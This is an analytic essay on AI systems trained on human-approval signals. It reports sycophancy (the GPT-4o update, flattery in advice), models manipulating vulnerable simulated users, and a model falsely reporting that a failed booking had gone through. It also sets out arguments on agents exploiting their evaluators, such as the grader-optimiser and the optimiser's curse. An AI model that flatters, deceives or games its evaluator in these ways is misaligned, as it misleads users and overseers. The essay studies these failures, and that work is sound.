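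Rewarding smiles improved the outcome here, on a measure not used in training. One reason is that the program had few ways to raise its score. It could not pay viewers, alter the webcam image or draw anything outside Sketch RNN's repertoire, so it could raise the score only by drawing sketches that made people smile. People who smiled at their own faces would have done so whichever sketch was on the screen, which makes the data noisier but does not favour bad drawings. The scribble is more worrying, because if people had regularly found scribbles funny, a program with a more powerful search and more data might have learned to draw them.

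### Cheerful chatbots

A chatbot has more influence over people than a sketch does. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on signs of enjoyment in what users typed. They scored the sentiment of users' replies with a program that had learned from Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis would suit a text, and gave cheerful emojis a high weight. They also rewarded the chatbots based on how often the user typed "ha", how many words the user wrote and how long the conversation lasted. One reward, for asking questions, depended only on the chatbot's words.

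The chatbots learned from a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. Ninety paid workers then talked to the new chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. Among the chatbots trained on a single signal, the one trained on sentiment had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on users' up and down votes got 13.0, which the researchers attributed to people voting too rarely. The margins of error were around 1.5 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but sentiment was at least a usable signal.

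It is less clear that the training helped at all. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that the trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the original chatbot did, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The researchers attribute this to their rewards not fully covering what makes a conversation good.

The chatbots they trained without a KL penalty, which discourages drifting away from ordinary language, did much worse than those trained with it. They asked a question on every turn and filled every message to the maximum length with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became polite and encouraging, and the one rewarded for laughter was the most supportive and cheerful. Being nice to people probably produces happier replies, and there is little wrong with that in a short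 chat with a stranger, but whether it is what people need depends on what they are talking about.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Since 2019, language models have become good enough to simulate users. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate people who want to talk about a problem. Each simulated person has a personality, a history and a hidden aim for the conversation. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how this person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The model trained on this reward, the fairly small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was instructed to cheer up a friend.

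Of the systems described here, this one is closest to a modern version of Hibbard's plan, although nobody feels the happiness. The best version, which wrote out its thoughts before each reply, improved a great deal on 100 new scenarios.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that ended with a score below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average score in everyday chat, which training did not cover | 37.8 | 62.1 |
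| Mathematics test | 77.8 | 76.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, scored 82.4 on the same scenarios. A language model judge also rated the trained model as better than before on all five skills it assessed, including understanding the user's underlying problem. Before training, the model tended to give a structured list of solutions too quickly, which most people don't want from a friend.

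It is harder to tell how much of this would carry over to people. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and the main test, so the test would not reveal a habit that works on DeepSeek-V3 but not on people. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator that did not disclose its aims and responded well only to replies that addressed them. The best model scored 59.6 with this simulator. Anyone would score lower with a stricter simulator, so the drop does not prove that the model was exploiting the original one, but the original did respond well to general encouragement even when that encouragement did not address its aims.

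The model also praised users much more as training went on. The researchers regard this, along with a rise in replies that addressed hidden feelings, as genuine empathy, and they note that the high scores did not come simply from longer replies. In some conversations, though, the simulated person's hidden aim may explain these changes. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person believes they did nothing wrong and wants to hear it. In another 57, they want sincere praise for what they did. Agreement and praise raise the score in these scenarios whether or not the person deserves them. In 66 others, the person wants help reflecting on their own behaviour, so the reward favoured giving people what they wanted, which was not always flattery.

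The emotion rewards in the full title are "verifiable" in the sense that their derivation can be traced through the simulator's reasoning, but nobody can verify the feeling itself. Earlier work found that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which is a good reason to use the simulator for measurement. But that work used the simulator to evaluate models, and the correlation might weaken once a model has been trained to raise the score.

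### Hearts, thumbs and the GPT-4o update

Companies with many users can get simpler signals by letting them react to a message with a heart or a thumb. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained partly on a reward model that predicted whether a user would give a "love" reaction. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation the user typed gibberish and the chatbot answered "Bye!" every time.

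This happened because people in the training data mostly gave love reactions as they were finishing a conversation. People tend to say goodbye and give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, but the chatbot could say goodbye without the pleasant chat, much as a model told to add tests can write them without careful work. The researchers suggest maximising predicted love only among answers that a separate reward model scores as very helpful, instead of adding the two scores as they had done.

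Counting a word was enough to spot this failure, but flattery is harder to detect, as OpenAI discovered when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such excessive agreement or flattery is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

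OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the causes. Training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its assessment early, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

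It is clearer why the tests missed the sycophancy. OpenAI's prepared evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on these measures, so the trial was not an independent check on the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

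In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records what a user thinks of an answer just after reading it. If the answer encourages the user to quit a job or cut off a relative, they rate it long before they see the consequences.

### When a few users reward bad advice

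In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation how much worse the results of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could get. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models. The researchers wrote these users so that some bad answers would please them. The experiment tests whether a model learns to find and exploit such weaknesses, but does not measure how common they are.

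Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence and liked being encouraged. It also learned to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Like the robotic hand, it learned to make a failed task look successful, in this case by reporting that the booking had gone through.

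In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is a fair assumption for the bookings, since no user could see the tool, but an unrealistic one for people seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Most rated sound advice higher, but a minority could be won over by harmful advice. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions often suggested that these users were gullible, but other cues worked too.

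A small calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, and these rates are reversed for the vulnerable 2%.

| How the model treats people | Average approval | Approval among the vulnerable 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everybody | 88.6% | 20% |
| Harmful encouragement for everybody | 21.4% | 90% |
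| Encouragement only for the vulnerable | 90.0% | 90% |

If the model can't tell users apart, it scores best by advising everybody well. Once it can, it scores higher by treating the two groups differently, and no amount of good feedback from the majority will prevent this. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement of 1.4 points. The held-out test of the face program had the same weakness.

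Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also revealed little, since many of the models trained on user feedback scored about the same as before. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained models' scores did not differ from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it made the models look better on the benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data was often more effective. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to recognise this way of avoiding a bad rating.

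The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified encouraging a vulnerable user by appealing to that user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate. Still, the result suggests that developers should not be much reassured by finding only kind intentions in the reasoning of a model trained this way.

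These results come from simulated users and models that are small by today's standards, though larger Gemma models of up to 27 billion weights behaved similarly. Repeating the experiments on real people would mean encouraging some of them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about facts and code. They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

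### How people rate flattery and what it does to them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people can tell when flattery is bad for them. If they can, they might rate it poorly and the problem would correct itself. The researchers first measured how common flattery is. From a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, they chose 2,000 cases in which the community had decided that the user was in the wrong. On average, replies from eleven widely used language models contradicted that verdict in 51% of these cases.

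In one experiment, 804 people read about such a quarrel from the writer's side, then read an answer that either supported the writer or agreed with the community. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to flatter or not. Participants in both experiments then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on that scale.

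| | Reading about a quarrel | Discussing their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How much in the right they felt | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a system trained on these ratings would learn to give answers that make people less inclined to apologise. One possible reason is that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

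The experiments only measured what people said they would do, and did not check whether they apologised. In the second, nobody independently established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The first avoids this problem, but its participants were imagining somebody else's quarrel. Together, the two make a fairly strong case, and the evidence has since grown. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, and find that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

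Sycophancy was still common in some kinds of conversation in 2026. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a report by Anthropic on how people ask its language model, Claude, for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, which the report describes as exceptions. Conversations on these subjects usually lack a fact that would quickly show the user that the flattery was unfounded.

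*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how users rated real conversations that might undermine their control over their own lives by distorting what they believe, what they value or how they act. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. This does not establish that users liked the harmful parts, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated better answers.

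The pattern changed when there was evidence that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that were not really theirs, but still above average when users had come to believe something false. Perhaps the first group had noticed that something was wrong, while people who hold a false belief generally don't know that it is false. Asking for ratings later, after people have lived with the advice, might catch some of the harm that an immediate thumbs-up misses, though it would not help with users who are still convinced.

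## Whether a recogniser should be the goal or only a training signal

A chatbot that has learned from thumbs-up ratings to flatter people may do so only because training rewarded flattery, without trying to get a thumbs-up. A different system might work out which answer the user would rate most highly and write it for that reason. If users began to prefer blunt answers, this second system would become blunt as soon as it detected the change, whereas the first would need more training.

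In 2022, two researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, argued that nobody should build systems that aim for high ratings. They called an agent a grader-optimiser if its main aim is to produce plans that a given evaluator scores highly. The evaluator can be a recogniser, a person or a formula. It need not exist, since a machine could look for the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated most highly.

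An agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimiser. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator to plan a day out. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

### Two children

The researchers illustrate the difference with a mother who can choose what her son cares about. He has been getting into trouble at school. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he becomes what they call value-child. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, he becomes evaluation-child.

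At first the two children act alike, because evaluation-child can't think of a better way to impress his mother than doing his homework. As he gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates plans involving the teacher more highly. So he works a little less and spends more time near the gym teacher. Much later, he understands her judgement well enough to find a flaw in it. If he draws certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his mental model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

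Value-child has no reason to look for such symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work. He may still make mistakes, but he doesn't benefit from his mother's mistakes.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against grader-optimisers has four premises:

1. The agent carries out the plan to which the evaluator gives the highest score.
2. The evaluator scores some possible plans much too highly.
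3. An agent that searches widely and skilfully enough will find some of these plans.
4. At least one of them scores higher than every plan that really achieves the goal.

A sufficiently able agent will therefore carry out a plan that exploits an error in the evaluator. Improving the agent's planning then makes it better at exploiting such errors rather than at achieving the goal.

The first premise is true by definition for an agent that always finds the best-scoring plan. The second is plausible because there are so many plans. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 100 steps has 10^100 plans, and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Even a group of enhanced humans who could spend 5,000 years evaluating each plan would have weaknesses. A plan might confuse them so badly that they stopped early and gave it a huge score.

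The researchers expect a superintelligent grader-optimiser to exploit an evaluator of a simple goal, such as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, as surely as an evaluator of human values. They infer that the difficulty comes from this design, not from the complexity of what people want.

There are exceptions. No clever plan can fool an evaluator that gives 1 point for sitting on a particular chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 for everything else. When a critic raised this example, one of the researchers agreed and narrowed the claim to cases where people want the agent to find a plan they could not have specified themselves. Those are the cases where people would want a very capable planner.

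### The optimiser's curse

The best-looking of many options tends to be worth less than it seems, for the same reason that the picture editor's selection favoured the program's errors. This is called the optimiser's curse. Suppose every plan is worth 0 and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem to be worth about 1.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

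In this case the agent gets less than it expected but loses nothing, since all the other plans were worthless too. When plans differ in value, a wider search can still help. If their real values also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of a million plans scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, which is half its score but much more than an average plan is worth.

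So the argument holds only if the evaluator makes enormous errors on a few plans. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is worthless but the evaluator gives it a score of 100.

| Plans considered | Score of the best ordinary plan | Its real value | Chance that a worthless plan wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 99.995% |

Searching through more candidates for a high recogniser score improves the result up to a point and then ruins it. Something similar happened with generated faces, where keeping only the highest-scoring of many produced green goo.

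A standard remedy is to be more sceptical of high estimates. In this example, halving every score gives the right expected value for ordinary plans, but the worthless plan keeps 50 points and still wins. To reject it, the agent would have to know in advance that scores as high as 100 are signs of an error. Any such correction depends on assumptions about how values and errors vary, and a wide enough search will find plans for which those assumptions are badly wrong.

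Whether real evaluators have such errors is an empirical question. Reward models do. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that reward models scored highly, though they deliberately searched outside ordinary language to find it.

### Keeping the evaluator ahead

Developers could improve the evaluator as the agent improves. Checking a plan often takes less skill than inventing it, so the evaluator might stay ahead. The researchers reply that checking is easier only for plans nobody has designed to mislead. If two people are equally clever and one wants only a high rating from the other, an honest plan is probably not the best one to submit. One researcher was about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that they will fail even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

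Those figures are personal judgements, but Go provides some evidence for them. Go programs learn largely by playing against themselves, so they are trained to resist an opponent that improves as they do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attack on the Go program KataGo. The attacking program was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The attack still worked when KataGo searched far more deeply than normal. The result shows that a system can be extremely good on average and still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses, though a Go program isn't an evaluator of plans.

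The same article gives subjective odds for when developers will make AI systems that nobody can exploit to cause a catastrophe: 20% before AI transforms the world, 45% afterwards and 35% never. A later result on reward models is more encouraging, since retraining stopped the particular attack that Bukharin and colleagues had used.

One critic thinks the argument against grader-optimisers demands too much of the evaluator, which only has to be right about the plans that this particular agent could find, not about every possible plan. The evaluator could also be given more than the finished plan. If the plan is to make a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond, an evaluator given only those instructions can hardly tell what they are for. It would be much harder to fool if it could also read the reasoning behind the plan, or even examine how the agent was trained.

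Another critic would let the evaluator refuse to judge a plan. Given 5,000 years to assess one, he would spend the first 4,999 carefully improving himself and his AI assistants, and would return an error message if he still didn't trust his judgment. One of the researchers answered that any procedure short of perfection will be hacked. That seems too strong, because a refusal gives the agent no score to exploit. But the evaluator has to refuse in the right cases, and a plan that misleads it might also increase its confidence in its judgment.

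The researchers also object that a grader-optimiser wastes effort even if its evaluator successfully resists being fooled. One part of the system searches for plans that the evaluator will misjudge, while the evaluator works to judge them correctly. The researchers compare this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. The contest uses effort that could go towards making diamonds, their most frequent example of a goal.

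### Searching less

If the danger comes from wide searches for the highest score, the agent could instead pick at random from the top 1% of plans. Of the million plans in the table, 10,000 would qualify, and only about ten of those would be worthless, so the agent would choose a worthless plan about once in a thousand tries. The rest of the time, its plan would be worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 3.4 for the best ordinary plan.

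A capped score works in a similar way. If the cap is 4 points, about 2,300 ordinary plans reach it along with the ten worthless ones, and an agent that picks among them at random will usually do well. If the cap is 7, usually only the worthless plans reach it. Whoever sets the cap therefore needs some idea of what good plans can achieve.

The researchers accept that good plans might reach a capped maximum, but suspect that many bad ones would too. They also ask where the pool of plans comes from. In the example, we assumed that most plans are harmless. If a machine strings actions together at random, nearly all the resulting plans will achieve nothing. Most of the few that are expected to produce a great many diamonds might do so by building another powerful machine with its own aims. The KL penalty used on chatbots avoids part of this problem by using ordinary text as its pool, but there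 is no comparable collection of safe superhuman plans.

People seldom consider many plans. One of the researchers says he usually considers at most three, and most of the work goes into thinking of them. He expects realistic agents to do the same and to avoid the worst of the optimiser's curse. A critic replied that considering only three plans does not by itself make a machine safe. A very capable machine's three plans must be remarkably good, so some process has already selected them strongly, and that process could have selected for the wrong thing.

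The critics also point out that, throughout history, people have considered few plans and still joined cults or adopted disastrous ideologies. The researcher answered that other people have often designed those ideas to win converts, so the victims face an outside adversary. But some destructive ideas seem to come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. A machine that could do the intellectual work of a whole society might have to search about as much as a society does, and might come across dangerous ideas as often.

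### Using the recogniser only in training

The researchers do not object to using evaluators in training. One of them proposes starting with a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it picks up a diamond. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the diamond. The researcher hopes these include the model's internal representation of diamonds, so that the model learns to seek diamonds and keeps seeking them after the rewards stop.

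Using the evaluator only as a training signal would make its task much easier. It would only have to judge correctly what the agent does in training, not every plan a superintelligence might imagine. Once the agent cared about diamonds, it would have no more reason to fool the evaluator than value-child has to fool his mother.

Training is itself a search for a higher score, though. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the danger that a system will exploit a second system used to train or check it. The danger is rated high when the second system is a reward model that provides the training signal, because training then pushes directly towards the reward model's errors. It is rated low to medium for a tool that only inspects the system. Even then, some pressure remains if developers use the tool's results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its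 settings.

Training by small adjustments to weights exploits a recogniser's flaws much less cleverly than a superintelligent planner would, but well enough to cause trouble. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the recogniser served only as a training signal, and the gold score still fell. Those experiments do not show whether the language models had come to aim at the recogniser's score or had just picked up habits that raised it. The difference matters because a model that aims at the score will look for new ways to raise it instead of just repeating bad habits.

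### Learned values can also be wrong

Several critics argued that the comparison between the two children is unfair because it assumes that the mother succeeds in giving value-child exactly the values she wanted. She might instead produce a child who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses, and his grades would keep falling.

The same could happen with diamonds. Suppose the agent once puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and the people watching reward it by mistake. The reward then strengthens a tendency to make pictures of diamonds. Or suppose it learns to seek pretty, transparent stones. In training, this leads it to diamonds, but later it might fill the universe with clear quartz.

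One critic described this as the same conflict seen from a different side. The programmer's idea of a diamond differs from the evaluator's in the case of a grader-optimiser, and from the agent's in the case of an agent with its own values. This agent isn't trying to exploit anything, and from its point of view it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds, but to the programmer it looks just like an agent that has found a loophole.

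The researcher who proposed the diamond training replied that values, unlike an evaluator, don't have to be perfect. In his view, a value is a large collection of habits that influence decisions in particular situations. A person who likes sweets might reach for them when they see them, plan to buy some when hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. If the last habit disappeared, the person would still like sweets. Similarly, one student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably do well at school.

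This is convincing about missing habits, but it doesn't answer the objection about quartz. An agent that lacks one of its diamond-seeking habits makes slightly fewer diamonds, but an agent that seeks transparent stones uses all its ability to pursue the wrong goal. The researcher emphasised that values guide an agent's optimising and are not what it optimises for. The critic objected to exactly this, because an agent with a wrong value would then use all its intelligence to act on it.

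A defender of the researchers' position argued that grader-optimisers are still worse off. Training could give any agent the wrong aim, and a grader-optimiser might learn to serve a different evaluator from the one intended, but it would also search for its evaluator's errors. The critic answered that the size of the problems matters more than their number, since one very wrong value could do more harm than two small discrepancies. A supporter of agents with their own values later agreed that such agents weren't obviously the better choice, though he still found them more promising on balance.

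### An agent moved by its concept of a diamond

The hardest case for the distinction is one of the researchers' own examples. Suppose an agent contains a humanlike concept of a diamond and scores each plan by how strongly the predicted result activates that concept. If it searches all possible plans for the strongest activation, it will probably find objects that activate the concept more than diamonds do. Feature visualisation finds such inputs for units in image networks. A concept inside the agent is therefore also a recogniser, and scoring plans internally does not by itself make the agent safe.

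The difference is supposed to lie in how the agent uses the concept. The researcher sketched a program for an agent with a diamond value. It starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. One critic was surprised because this looked to him like an ordinary search for high-scoring plans. A defender of the distinction admitted he was somewhat confused about how to define it exactly, and said he had therefore relied on examples.

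The most important proposed difference is that the agent also chooses what to think about. Before it explores a family of plans, it predicts whether doing so will lead to more diamonds. For example, it might consider simulating a manipulative superintelligence for advice. If it expects the simulation to talk it into a useless plan, it will think about better ways to manufacture diamonds instead. A grader-optimiser would accept the manipulation if it raised the score.

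This defence should work for mistakes that the agent would later regret. Another participant in the discussion distinguished how good a plan seems beforehand from how good it seems afterwards. For example, someone may talk you into trying coffee, which you then find disgusting. A sensible agent has reason to guard against such disappointments. But an agent whose concept responds to quartz as strongly as to diamond will not be disappointed by quartz, so it has no reason to guard against this error or even to regard it as one.

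A concept's boundary can matter even if the concept starts out nearly right. One critic imagined an agent that runs a huge number of diamond factories and finds a process that uses less energy but adds some impurities. On that scale, saving even 0.001% of the energy would be worth a lot, so the agent would have a strong incentive to find out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its programmers might draw the line somewhere else, but by then they might have no say.

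*contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* predicts, more pessimistically, that training might leave the agent with a jumble of aims that were only correlated with collecting diamonds, and that the best possible world by those aims would probably consist of something other than diamond. The reply in the same exchange rejects this for an agent that still has a strong diamond value when its aims settle into a stable compromise. It adds that an agent devoted to a single quantity such as diamonds is probably extremely hard to make, and that imagining unlimited computing power misleads people into thinking about searches over every plan. The reply helps only if the diamond value really is a value for diamonds, which is the point in dispute.

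Another objection is that the training might not produce a capable agent. If every task is about picking up diamonds, the result may be a simple robot that never learns to think. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but their rewards would also strengthen any other aims that help it succeed.

### Scoring the predicted world

A machine rewarded for happy faces can also use a recogniser to choose plans in different ways. It might predict what score the camera system will record after each plan and choose the plan with the highest score. Or, as one of Yudkowsky's critics suggested, it might predict the future state of the world and apply its current recogniser to that prediction. The two methods rate some plans very differently.

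| Plan | Judged by the expected recorded score | Judged by the predicted world |
|---|---|---|
| Make people happier | high | high |
| Hold a photograph up to the camera | high | low, if the recogniser can tell a photograph from a person |
| Replace the recogniser with one that always gives 1 | high | no gain, because the present recogniser does the judging |
| Wire people's faces into smiles | high | low, if the recogniser considers more than faces |
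| Make something that the recogniser mistakes for a happy person | high, if the camera sees it | high |

Judging the predicted world removes the motive to tamper with the camera or the stored score, but the agent is still a grader-optimiser. Evaluation-child already judges imagined futures using his model of his mother, and his symbols on the blackboard work even though she never sees them.

Judging plans by their predicted results also requires a different recogniser. One trained on photographs can't be applied to a prediction about somebody's life, so people would have to label descriptions of whole situations, including many that nobody has experienced. Those labels could still be based on appearances. The machine's predictions will also contain errors, and a wide search will favour plans whose results the machine has overestimated.

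One critic doubted that fooling an evaluator inside the machine would be dangerous. A machine may have to seize control of things to tamper with a real evaluator, but a plan that just happens to score too high might be harmless nonsense. The researcher replied that an evaluator can be misled in many more ways in the real world than in a video game, because a real situation can trigger a particular person's fears and desires. That explains why errors would be common but not why they would be harmful. Molecular smileys are a clearer case, because a machine could predict them perfectly and would still have reason to acquire as much matter as possible to make them from.
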